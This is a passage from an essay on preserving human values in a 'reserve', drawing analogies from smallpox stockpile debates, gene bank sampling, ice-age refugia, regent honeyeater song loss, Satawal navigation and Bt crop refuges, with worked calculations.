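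In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) raises problems that matter more for a reserve. A chalk drawing on a pavement has worth, yet nobody has reason to preserve it for as long as possible. Cohen's principle also gives no reason to bring back what is already gone. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, starts hosting children's birthday parties and turns into a Christian rock label. If the new college has some worth, the principle favours keeping it, not restoring the old one. Applied to values, Cohen's reasoning would protect a custom until it died out, and then protect whatever replaced it. It supports a refuge for values that people still hold, but it does not help with the fourth premise, which is about bringing values back.

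Other philosophers think the reason to preserve something depends on people caring about it. Nebel describes Samuel Scheffler's view that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the pain of breaking an attachment. Both accounts handle Nebel's examples better, but they give outsiders less reason to act. If nobody is attached to a value any more, neither account provides much reason to store it.

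### Variety for selection to work on

The economist Robin Hanson worries about the loss of variety because he thinks humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures, as he argues in *Our Big Oops*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. Three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart. War, famine or disease weakened any culture that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours soon took its place.

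Hanson thinks selection still works well on things individuals can vary on their own, such as business methods. He worries about norms that are hard for one person to change alone. For those, he sees a single elite world culture where there used to be great variety, activists pushing for rapid change, and hardly any cultures dying out. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which reconstructs a talk he gave in 2024, identifies his underlying premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

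His main evidence is falling fertility. He expects small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, 300,000 people would become almost ten billion after 300 years, or 15 doublings (300,000 × 2¹⁵), but only if nothing interrupted the trend.

There are several reasons to doubt the argument. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with one world culture, although national averages could hide a convergence among elites. A commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that societies no longer need to die out in a famine to correct their mistakes, because they have science. *Cultural Evolution*, an economic theory of how cultures came to differ, likewise combines selection with adaptation that parents pass on and with borrowing between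 groups. Another commenter objects that the change Hanson describes has a direction, so "drift" is the wrong word. Hanson does count predictable change as drift, such as a return to foragers' habits of more leisure and less religion. Hanson thinks many small, insular groups would help, but drift in the stricter sense of random change is faster in small populations, so each group would drift more.

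A value reserve that keeps communities going prevents them from failing, and selection needs failure as well as variety. The reserve would supply the variety Hanson wants but remove the test that makes variety useful to him. Hanson concedes that splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Survival also doesn't show that a culture's values are right, since societies that kept slaves lasted for thousands of years.

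### Values people are right to lose

Before the American Civil War, many white Southerners held that slavery was good for everyone involved, including the enslaved. Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good" in 1837, and the writer George Fitzhugh defended it in books. This was a real value, because people judged and acted by it. When most people abandoned it, value diversity fell in each of Stirling's three respects. Very few people would want that diversity back, and moral progress consists partly of such losses.

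The second premise can survive the objection, since it claims only that some lost values would be worth having. But someone must then use the moral views of the day to decide which values are worth keeping, and the argument from option value began with the worry that those views might be wrong. The history of abolition shows why the worry is reasonable. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers to condemn slavery, and the Quaker meetings put the petition aside. The Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. Quakers later made up most of the small committee that began the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787. A small, rather separate community had developed a standard that most people then considered eccentric, and it spread. But the Quakers were working out a new value rather than keeping an old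 one, so the case supports leaving room for odd communities more than it supports storing values.

### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for decades over whether to keep the smallpox virus, which nobody wants released. The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that smallpox no longer occurred anywhere. By the mid-1980s all known stocks of the virus were in two centres, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), an expert committee recommended destroying the stocks by the end of 1993, then by June 1995, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, recommended June 1999. All three dates passed without the stocks being destroyed.

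In 1998 WHO asked its 191 member states for their views. Of the 79 that replied, 74 wanted the virus destroyed, one did not, and four were undecided. The experts who met in January 1999 were less united. Five wanted destruction that year, two wanted it eventually, with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep the virus. The last two argued that nobody should rule out useful scientific knowledge that might emerge later, which is essentially the argument from option value. Some of their colleagues agreed that such findings might be useful but worried more about the virus escaping.

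In 2002 the Assembly removed the deadline by allowing research to continue until it had met all its goals. According to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011), African countries pressed for a new deadline in 2006, and the Assembly postponed the discussion. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, defended keeping the virus because it alters the human immune response in ways that scientists had barely begun to understand. By contrast, *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that the approved research was largely complete and that hostile states could use the stocks to justify weapons of their own. If the stocks were destroyed, any new case would also have to be deliberate. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, told The Independent, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it."

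The stocks still exist. WHO reports on its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* web page that in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping them and plans a review by 2029. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to the Russian store in November 2025 and to the American one in April and May 2026. The option-value argument has lasted because there is always a possibility of learning something more. It also mattered that two countries held the virus, since in 1998 the great majority of the countries that replied wanted it destroyed.

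The experts of 1999 all wanted to keep copies of the virus's DNA, and also killed virus, which laboratories needed as a reference for diagnosing monkeypox. They disagreed only about whether to keep the live virus.

This distinction carries over to harmful values fairly well. Calhoun's speeches and Fitzhugh's books resemble the killed virus. Historians can study them, and readers who know the arguments can recognise them when somebody makes them again about another group. A community that lived by those values would need people to enslave. Live smallpox virus can be kept in a freezer where it infects nobody, but a value can't be stored alive in this way, because it is alive only while people judge and act by it. There can therefore be a strong case for keeping a record of a harmful value but none for keeping a community that practises it.

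Records carry some risk too. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten ampoules of live smallpox virus more than 60 years old. Scientists have also rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes from these two facts that destroying the official stocks would be pointless. The horsepox work also means that a record of smallpox DNA is now closer to being a stock of the virus than it was in 1999. Books have always been stocks of ideas in this sense, since a reader can take up an idea without a laboratory.

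One precaution is to add commentary. After the copyright on Hitler's *Mein Kampf* expired, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition in 2016 with about 3,500 notes in which historians correct the text and trace its claims. Burning the remaining copies would have achieved little, for much the same reason that destroying the known virus might achieve little.

Slavery is an easy case because its victims could neither consent nor leave. Mill discussed a harder one, the polygamy of the Mormons in Utah. He thought it was a bad institution, especially for women, but opposed sending outsiders to suppress it as long as the members accepted it and were free to leave. By that standard, the founders of a reserve could include communities whose values they think are harmful, provided the harm falls on adults who have accepted it. The standard is much less helpful in cases involving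 children, or values such as strict obedience, which some countries consider harmful and others do not.

### How conservationists choose

Even if a reserve leaves out the worst values, it will not have room for all the others. Gene banks faced the same problem when their collections grew too large for breeders to examine. In 1984 the plant scientist Otto Frankel proposed that each bank choose a core collection, a small set of samples that represents the diversity of a crop with as little repetition as possible. Anthony Brown worked out the theory and estimated in 1989 that a well-chosen tenth of a collection would usually contain at least 70% of its gene variants.

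The curator first sorts the samples into groups, for instance by region, and then decides how many to take from each. Suppose that three groups contain 10,000, 1,000 and 100 samples, and the core collection has room for about 100. Taking them in proportion gives 90, 9 and 1, which leaves the smallest group almost unrepresented. Taking equal numbers gives 33 from each, which may be too many from a group whose members are nearly identical. A common compromise is to use the logarithms of the group sizes, here 4, 3 and 2, which gives about 44, 33 and 22. For values, the groups could be languages, religions or regions, and the choice among the three rules would determine how much weight minorities get. The samples left out of the core stay in the bank, so the core only determines what people look at first.

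A collector in the field faces a different question, which is how many plants to sample before moving on. In 1975 Donald Marshall and Brown suggested a target of 95% certainty of catching every gene variant that makes up at least 5% of a population. For a value the sum is easy. If 5% of people hold it, the chance that a randomly chosen person does not is 0.95, and the chance that n people all do not is 0.95ⁿ. A sample therefore includes at least one holder with probability

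1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For n = 59 this is 0.951, and for 58 it is just under 0.95, so 59 people are enough. The size of the country makes almost no difference. Rarity makes a great deal, because the sample needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of holders:

| Share of people who hold the value | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one holder |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The figure of 59 applies to one value at a time. If there are ten such values, held independently of one another, a sample of 59 people has only about a 61% chance (0.951¹⁰) of including a holder of each, and raising that chance to 95% takes 103 people. Finding one holder is also of limited use. A single seed may grow into a plant that produces more seed, but a custom of hospitality needs hosts, guests and neighbours who expect it. A collector would need to sample a little over 300 people to have a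 95% chance of finding ten holders of a value that 5% of people hold.

The calculation assumes a random sample, but values come in clusters. Suppose that one person in a thousand in a country holds a certain duty, but 60% of the people in one valley do. A national sample would need almost 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including a holder, while a sample of four people from the valley would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴). Marshall and Brown similarly advised seed collectors to take modest samples from as many places as possible. With values, this works only if the collector asks the right questions, because a questionnaire records only the answers to what is on it, whereas a seed holds all of a plant's genes, including those that nobody has thought about.

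Neither method considers cost. The economist Martin Weitzman brought it in with a problem about Noah, who has to decide which species to take on an ark that is too small for all of them. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, looked for a ranking that would preserve the most diversity on a limited budget. As Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains, a fairly simple rule comes very close to the best choice, whatever the budget. Noah gives each species a score,

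R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

and boards them from the highest score down until the money runs out. D is how distinctive the species is, for which one possible measure is the distance to its nearest common ancestor with another species. U is its usefulness or appeal apart from its contribution to diversity, ΔP is how much the project raises its chance of survival, and C is what the project costs.

The rule can be tried on three values with invented numbers:

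| Value | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to take in strangers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| A duty to consult the ancestors | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| A duty to avenge a killing | 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.06 |

The duty to the ancestors ranks first, although fewer people would miss it, because nothing else resembles it and it costs little to protect. A budget of 1 saves only this duty, and a budget of 3 saves hospitality as well. Revenge is left out because its U is so negative. If the founders thought it somewhat less harmful and set U at −0.6, its score would be positive, and a budget of 4 would save it too. Setting U is a moral judgment that the founders have to make before the formula can produce a ranking.

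In practice people tend to give U too much weight. Weitzman and Andrew Metrick found that attention and money for endangered species went mostly to large animals with fur or feathers. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) illustrates their finding with the sand skink, a small, neglected Florida lizard. A value reserve would probably have a similar bias, with hospitality finding sponsors easily and the harsher duties struggling to find them.

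D is harder to estimate for values than for species. Biologists can reasonably start from a family tree, but even they disagree about how to measure diversity, and Mulier, Courtois and Figuières (2015) complain that there are too many indices. Values pass between communities that have no common origin, so a tree would often mislead. Surveys can measure distances between groups, but only on the questions asked. The distances between the values themselves are still a matter of judgement, as they are in Rao's measure.

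Weitzman's ark also leaves out interactions between species. CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research agency, points out that predators and prey would meet on board, so his rule is mainly useful for zoos and similar stores. When Courtois, Figuières and Mulier added these interactions in 2014, the best choice of species changed radically. Values depend on one another at least as much as species do. A duty to take in strangers would be hard to keep up if guests no longer felt a matching duty not to steal, so the score of one value would depend on which others had already been chosen.

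An archive has an ordinary budget. Recording the answers of a few thousand people from many communities is cheap, and the collector hardly needs to rank their values. A living community depends mostly on its members, who give their time and sometimes give up chances elsewhere to keep a value going, and no planner can allocate that. Eser recalls that when governments negotiated the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, poorer countries objected to calling diversity a "common heritage", because the phrase hid the fact that they had most of the genetic resources while rich countries had most of the means to exploit them. She leaves it to the people concerned to discuss and choose what to pass on. They could use Weitzman's rule to work out what each option would cost, but they would have to settle D and U themselves.

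## How small, separate populations survive in refugia

Choosing which values to protect achieves little if the communities that live by them cannot last. Nobody has observed a reserve of values for long enough to know how well such communities survive. But biologists have studied populations that spent whole ice ages in refugia, and anthropologists have described people who kept old skills and customs in remote places.

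### Out of the ice

At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, ice covered Scandinavia and most of Britain, and much of the land to the south was cold, dry steppe. Oaks and hedgehogs could not live there. Most of their northern populations died out rather than retreating south. The survivors were populations that already lived in Iberia, Italy and the Balkans, and their descendants spread north when the climate warmed.

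The British biologist Godfrey Hewitt used DNA to reconstruct much of this history in the 1990s. Populations that spend an ice age apart accumulate different mutations, so the DNA of an animal in Poland can show which refugium its ancestors came from. Hedgehogs spread north from all three southern refugia, and their descendants still occupy broad bands across the continent. Nearly all the meadow grasshoppers north of the Alps and Pyrenees descend from the Balkan population, because the mountains held back the other two populations.

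Hewitt expected genetic diversity to be high in the south and low in the north. *Genetic Differentiation of Abies alba Outside Its Main Range* (2025), a study of silver fir, summarises his explanation that southern populations kept diverging through many ice ages, while northern populations died out each time and had to be re-established. Each new northern population also came from few founders. A few seeds at the front of the advance could fill new ground before others arrived, and the next few came from their offspring, so each step left some variants behind.

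The small flowering plant *Arabidopsis arenosa* fits this account well. Gene diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a stretch of DNA differ, which is Rao's measure with every distance set to 1. *The Evolutionary History of the Arabidopsis arenosa Complex* reports a gene diversity of 0.76 in the parts of the Eastern and Southeastern Alps that stayed free of ice and 0.73 in the Balkans, compared with 0.49 in northern Europe, which glaciers had covered, and 0.21 in the Western Alps.

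In 2003 Rémy Petit and colleagues tested the same expectation on 22 widespread species of European trees and shrubs, sampled in the same forests. In most species the Mediterranean populations differed strongly from one another, especially in species whose seeds did not travel far. But the most genetically diverse forests lay farther north, at middle latitudes, where lineages from separate refugia had met and mixed.

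Scots pine shows the pattern weakly. *Tracing Scots Pine Expansion in Europe Using Patterns of Rare Alleles* (2025) reports the highest diversity (0.0025) at Haguenau in eastern France, probably such a meeting place, and the lowest (0.0019) at an Italian site. The difference is small, though, and diversity across the continent still fell towards the north and east.

The silver fir study cites work by Comps and colleagues suggesting that the number of variants fell permanently during the spread north, even though mixing raised the chance that two gene copies differed. In Stirling's terms, mixing restored balance but not variety. A forest where two lineages meet may hold an even mixture of them, but it lacks the variants lost on the way. For a reserve of values, this suggests that separate communities supply the differences, and that contact between them gives individuals a wide range to choose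 from, which permanent separation would not.

Scots pine survived in a refugium in what is now Turkey, in a population genetically distinct from those in Europe. According to *Glacial vicariance in Eurasia*, this population probably added little to the forests that later covered the continent. Seas separated the Turkish trees from most of the empty land. By analogy, their survival would support the third premise of the case for a reserve, that values can be kept out of reach without being lost, but not the fourth, that people can bring them back into wider use.

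Biologists also disagree about how many refugia there were. *Glacial Refugia in Pathogens*, a study of a fungus that infects campion flowers, treats the three southern refugia as well established but notes growing evidence for others in the north and east. Small refugia close to the ice are the hardest to settle. In 2012 Laura Parducci and colleagues reported spruce and pine DNA up to about 22,000 years old in lake sediments in northern Norway, and concluded that conifers had survived the ice age in Scandinavia. Other specialists explained the DNA differently. A genetic study published in 2022 found that old spruces in central Sweden more probably descend from trees that arrived from the east soon after the ice melted.

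The dispute has lasted because a tiny population leaves few traces, so it is hard to prove that one existed and even harder to prove that none did. A value that survives in a few families would be similarly hard to find.

### What smallness costs

Small populations lose diversity even when every member is healthy and no variant is better than another. An animal carries two copies of most genes, so N animals carry 2N copies. Suppose that each copy in the next generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in this one. Two copies in the next generation then have a chance of 1/(2N) of coming from the same original, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies differed before. The expected gene diversity therefore shrinks by the same fraction in every generation, and after t generations it is

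H = H₀(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ,

where H₀ is the diversity at the start. With 50 breeding animals the population loses 1% per generation and has 90% left after ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 20 it loses 2.5% per generation and has 78% left.

| Breeding individuals | Diversity left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 8% |
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |

These are averages, and any single population may do better or worse. N is the number of individuals that breed, all assumed to have the same chance of leaving offspring. Real populations usually lose diversity faster than would be expected from a head count, because a few animals have most of the young.

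Rare variants are the most likely to be lost. Ten founders carry 95% of the original gene diversity on average. But they have only 20 copies of each gene, so if a variant made up 5% of the copies in the old population, the chance that no founder carries it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Drift eliminates different variants in different populations, which is a reason to have many refugia. Suppose a variant makes up half the copies of a gene in a population of 20. If the population is left alone for long enough, it will become uniform, with an even chance that the variant is lost. If ten such populations live apart, each will become uniform too, but the chance that all ten lose the variant is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Together the ten populations keep the diversity that each of them loses, but no member of any one population has access to it, which Mill would have thought bad for the members.

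The formula applies only roughly to values. If each person took a value from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, there would be N copies instead of 2N, and diversity would shrink twice as fast. A community of 50 would keep 82% of its diversity after ten generations, and one of 20 would keep 60%. Where children learn mostly from a few elders or teachers, N is closer to the number of teachers. But people do not copy at random. They prefer to learn from some people over others and argue about what they have learned, and either habit can speed up the loss or stop it.

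### The honeyeater's song

Many birds learn their songs from older birds, so a song can disappear while the species lives on. The regent honeyeater of south-eastern Australia used to travel in flocks of hundreds. People cleared much of its woodland, and The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* (2026) puts the wild population at roughly 250. A young male cannot learn from his father, who stops singing while he raises chicks and then drives them away. In his first year, the young male has to find other adult males to learn from, across a range of about 300,000 square kilometres.

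Many young male regent honeyeaters evidently fail to learn the usual song. Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, identified the songs of 146 wild males observed between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 27% did not sing the usual song of their region. Eighteen males (12%) had learned only the songs of other species, such as the little wattlebird or the noisy friarbird. These males had fewer other male regent honeyeaters near them, and at least four were more than 100 kilometres from the nearest known male.

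Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate. Crates and colleagues don't attribute this to the songs, because an isolated male also meets fewer females. Five of the 18 did pair and nest, and among nesting birds the male's song made no difference to whether chicks fledged. Whether the loss of song speeds up the species' decline is still unknown.

The variety of songs in the whole population had gone up, since the males now sang several kinds of borrowed song as well as versions of their own. A diversity score would therefore have risen even as the tradition broke down. A survey of a shrinking religious community could mislead in the same way if its young people had no elders nearby and each took up whatever their neighbours believed.

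The next change was faster. Some males sang the usual Blue Mountains song without its last three syllables, and at first they paired less often than the others. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues followed the population for three more years in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (2024). Among males whose song the researchers could identify, the share with the clipped song was 5% in 2015, 11% in 2019 and 91% in 2022. By then nobody could find a wild male with the full version.

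As the clipped song became normal, its singers found mates about as often as full singers had before, although those with mates nested less often than the full singers of earlier years. The sample is small, with 44 clipped singers in the later period, but the pairing rate is consistent with females having come to accept the song they mostly heard. If so, their preferences had changed along with the song, and their choice of mates no longer showed that part of it had been lost.

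Genetic diversity would have fallen very little in this time. Crates and colleagues put the effective population at about 100 pairs (N = 200), and Appleby and colleagues give a generation time of 3.4 years. The drift formula then predicts a loss of about half a percent over the two generations from 2015 to 2022. In the same period the full song went from 73% of identified singers to none. A population large enough to keep its genetic diversity can still be much too sparse to pass on learned behaviour such as song.

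### Teaching the song again

Zoos began breeding regent honeyeaters in 1995, starting with nestlings from the wild. The captive flock preserved the species' genes but lost its song in the first generation. Keepers raised the young males together, away from adults, and they grew up to sing something like the babbling of juveniles. Zoo-bred females came to prefer this song.

*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes three seasons of attempts to correct this. The researchers had two wild-born males that still sang the full Blue Mountains song, and recordings of 25 wild males, which they played from sunrise to sunset.

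| Season | Teaching | Young males per group | Learned the wild song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | None | 9 | None |
| 2020–21 | Recordings | 9 | None |
| 2020–21 | One live tutor | 13 | None |
| 2021–22 | Recordings | 4 and 5 | None |
| 2021–22 | One live tutor and recordings | 4 and 4 | 8 |

In the group of 13, the practising youngsters overwhelmed their tutor and seem to have learned from one another. With four pupils, the adult held his place at the feeder and the young birds interacted with him. In the third season, four of the successful pupils became tutors and, together with the two wild-born males, taught another 19. By the end, 32 males, or 42% of those in the zoos, sang songs that were statistically indistinguishable from the wild one.

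The experiment had to fit around the zoos' breeding work, so it does not cleanly separate the causes. In the first season the tutor arrived late, when the oldest birds had gone two and a half months without an adult, and this may have mattered as much as group size. The evidence that recordings alone don't work is stronger, because they failed in groups of nine, five and four.

The zoo birds are now the only known source of the full song. Wild females had grown used to the clipped version and might reject males that sang the full one, but the researchers kept to the full song. They reasoned that a breeding programme cannot follow every change in the wild and that the clipped song is probably a symptom of decline. It is unknown whether released birds can teach the full song to wild ones.

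The zoos also hold a narrower range of song than the wild population had. Much of the tradition has passed through two birds, and pupils with only live tutors resembled their own tutor more closely than the wild average. The song the zoo birds learned may not be very old. In recordings made between 1986 and 2011, males in the Blue Mountains mostly sang longer songs, more like those heard today in another region, the Northern Tablelands. The "traditional" song is the one that was common when researchers began to monitor the birds systematically. Founders of a value reserve would also have to choose a starting date, and would probably choose one within their own memory.

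Other birds recover more easily. *Conserving avian vocal culture*, a review by Crates, Appleby and colleagues (2025), compares the loss of songs with genetic drift. Saddlebacks that conservationists had moved to island refugia in New Zealand ended up with simpler songs that differed from island to island. Cirl buntings also lost songs when people moved a few of them to a new area, but as their numbers grew they regained as wide a range as the original population had. Captive zebra finches descended from birds raised without adult tutors returned to the wild type of song within four generations.

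The finches must have some inborn leaning towards that song, since nobody taught it to them. People may have similar leanings towards a few values, such as caring for children or returning a favour, which would probably reappear wherever people live together. A duty to consult the ancestors in a particular way would not reappear like this, so protecting values of that kind would do more good.

### Numbers and skill in Tasmania

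The honeyeaters had too few teachers within reach. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that human groups can lose skills for a related reason, even when every learner can reach the best teacher. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists had found that its people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish.

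In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies fall short, on average by an amount α. Results also vary, by an amount β, and now and then somebody surpasses the teacher. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the variation. Skill holds steady or grows if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). If the usual shortfall is five times the variation, about 83 people are enough to keep the skill going. If it is seven times the variation, the group needs about 616. A group below the threshold gets a little worse in every generation until it reaches a version simple enough to maintain.

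Critics have challenged both the model's mathematics and its account of history. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, changed the assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy, and found that the model largely held up. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three co-authors concluded that the model links population size to complexity only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

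Tasmania itself is a doubtful example. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review according to which Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes and clothes. The paper also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only those who saw one predecessor's planes improved their flight distance over the generations, and they improved no more than people who worked alone. Seeing more planes may have overloaded the other groups' memory.

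*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex ones. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that other researchers have found small populations with highly complex technology. Contact may explain some of these exceptions. In the simulation in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023), thinly spread camps kept useful practices as long as they picked them up from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them.

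So nobody can state a safe minimum size for a community that wants to preserve its way of life. Henrich's model also assumes a best performer whom everyone recognises, which is seldom the case with values. The model fits elaborate practices, such as a long ceremony or a body of customary law, better than it fits honesty, which a child can learn from almost any honest person.

### Refuge under domination

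Refuges in the wild are places that conditions happened to spare. The Mexican anthropologist Gonzalo Aguirre Beltrán saw that human refuges often exist because outsiders have little interest in transforming land that is poor or hard to reach. His *Regiones de refugio* (1967) describes such mountain, forest and desert areas of Latin America, where indigenous communities had kept languages, farming methods and beliefs that had vanished elsewhere.

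These communities were isolated but not independent. Each region had a town where Spanish-speaking people controlled trade, credit, courts and government. Aguirre Beltrán listed the ways the town kept its position, including racial segregation, political control, economic dependence and unequal treatment. An indigenous farmer who sold maize in the market got a bad price and could not easily take a better job, because those jobs went to Spanish-speaking people. These barriers oppressed indigenous people but also kept their customs distinct.

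Some of those customs, which visitors thought dated from before the Spanish conquest, were also partly a response to it. Eric Wolf, an anthropologist who studied similar villages in the 1950s, argued that their closed form, in which only members could hold land, was largely a product of Spanish rule.

Aguirre Beltrán wanted to end the domination by integrating indigenous people into the nation, and he helped to run government programmes to do so. Later critics accused such programmes of destroying the cultures they claimed to help. Any refuge of values faces this dilemma. If poverty and exclusion keep a community distinct, outsiders who value its distinctness have a motive to leave the poverty alone. By Mill's test, people who stay because they have no alternative have not chosen their way of life. A defensible reserve would have to survive its members getting good roads, fair prices and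 the chance to leave, which some reserves would not.

### The navigators of Satawal

Satawal, a coral island in Micronesia with a few hundred inhabitants, is a good example of a refuge that later helped to restore a lost skill elsewhere. Polynesians settled Hawaiʻi centuries ago in large canoes, navigating without instruments, but by the twentieth century no Hawaiian could navigate this way over long distances. On Satawal, men still learned a related art from their elders.

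A navigator there memorises the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set. He steers towards the star that rises over his destination, and when it has climbed too high he switches to the next one that rises at the same point. By day or under cloud, he holds his course by the angle of the ocean swells against the hull. To judge his progress, he picks an island to one side of the route and imagines that the canoe stands still while the island slides backwards beneath the stars. When the island lies under the star that marks the end of the voyage, he should be close to land.

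In 1973 a group in Hawaiʻi founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society to show that ancient Polynesian voyages could have been deliberate. They built a double-hulled canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, and asked Mau Piailug of Satawal to guide it. His grandfather had begun training him when he was a small child. In 1976 he guided the canoe roughly 2,500 miles from Hawaiʻi to Tahiti without instruments, in about a month. He later taught a young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, who navigated the round trip in 1980. In 2007, on Satawal, Piailug initiated Thompson and several others as master navigators.

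Satawal belonged to a chain of islands whose people sailed to one another, traded and shared navigators, so it could draw learners and teachers from a population larger than its own. This may explain how such a difficult skill survived on so small an island, which Henrich's model might otherwise seem to rule out. Even so, the skill was nearly lost. Piailug agreed to teach outsiders partly because young men at home were losing interest, and some people on Satawal objected to his giving the knowledge away. If the Hawaiians had asked a generation later, they might have found far fewer people who could teach them.

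The skill changed when it returned to Hawaiʻi. Thompson had also studied the sky on his own, partly in a planetarium, and he developed a Hawaiian star compass that divided the horizon into 32 equal parts. The purpose of the skill changed even more. Men on Satawal sailed to catch turtles and fish and to keep up ties with other islands. In Hawaiʻi the canoe became a source of pride for a people recovering their language and history, and between 2014 and 2017 *Hōkūleʻa* sailed round the world with a message about caring for the earth.

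The navigation of the first Hawaiians was lost for good. Hawaiians later learned a related tradition from other islands, which had kept only part of what the ancient voyagers knew and had changed over many generations. The pines of northern Europe and the honeyeaters in the zoos also carry partial, altered lineages. A community that protected its duty of hospitality from AI's influence for a century would probably also pass on a partial, altered version, and the people who adopted it would use it in their own ways.

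## Crop refuges that mix with their surroundings

Mountains and seas kept the populations of ice-age refugia separate and therefore different. Farmers who grow insect-killing crops need the opposite kind of refuge, because its insects protect the crop only if they fly out and mate with insects from the surrounding fields.

### How the refuge strategy works

Bt crops carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. These genes let the plants make proteins that kill some caterpillars and beetle larvae but harm few other animals. Farmers have grown Bt maize and cotton since 1996, and many now spray less insecticide. But a few insects carry a gene that lets them survive a Bt protein. If every plant in a region made that protein, only those insects would leave offspring.

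A crop refuge is a patch of ordinary plants near the Bt plants, where insects without resistance survive and breed. As the entomologists Tabashnik and Carrière (2017) explain in a review of two decades of field monitoring, the hope is that the rare resistant insects will mate with the many nonresistant ones from the refuge. Their offspring then inherit one copy of the resistance gene instead of two. If resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies to survive on the Bt plants, those offspring die when they feed on them.

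Suppose that the resistant version makes up 1% of the copies of the gene, and that insects mate at random. Among a million insects, 100 have two resistant copies (0.01² is one in 10,000) and 19,800 have one. The 100 survive anywhere, and the rest survive only in the refuge. If the refuge covers 20% of the land, about 200,000 of the others survive, including 3,960 with a single copy. The survivors carry 200 + 3,960 = 4,160 resistant copies out of about 400,000, which is 1.04%. In general, if q is the gene's share now and R is the refuge's share of the land, its share in the next generation is

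q′ = [q² + Rq(1 − q)] / [q² + R(1 − q²)].

| Refuge's share of the land | Gene's share after one generation | Generations until it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04% | 30 |
| 5% | 1.19% | 9 |
| None | 100% | 1 |

The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, has about five generations a year in Arizona. At that rate, the 20% refuge delays resistance for six years and the 5% refuge for less than two.

The resistance gene spreads slowly at first and then very fast. With a 20% refuge, its frequency is still below 4% after 20 generations, when only about one insect in 700 is resistant, but it reaches 65% after 30. A refuge planted late does little to slow the spread. If the gene's frequency is already 50%, it rises to 75% in one generation even with a 20% refuge.

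The result also depends heavily on the gene being recessive. In simulations from *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023), insects with one copy survived on the crop about a quarter as well as insects with two, a figure taken from the corn earworm. If 26% of single-copy insects survive on the Bt plants in the model above, the gene's frequency rises from 1% to 2% in one generation with a 20% refuge, and to 5.5% with a 5% refuge. Holding it to 1.1% requires a refuge on 70% of the land.

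Some resistance genes also handicap insects on plants without Bt, so a refuge can work against those genes directly. In laboratory studies that Carrière and Tabashnik collected, resistant insects did 30% worse than others in the absence of Bt where the pest had not overcome a Bt crop, and 14% worse where it had. The 30% figure leaves out one species that showed no handicap. Including that species lowers it to 21%, and the difference from 14% could then easily be chance.

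### The field record

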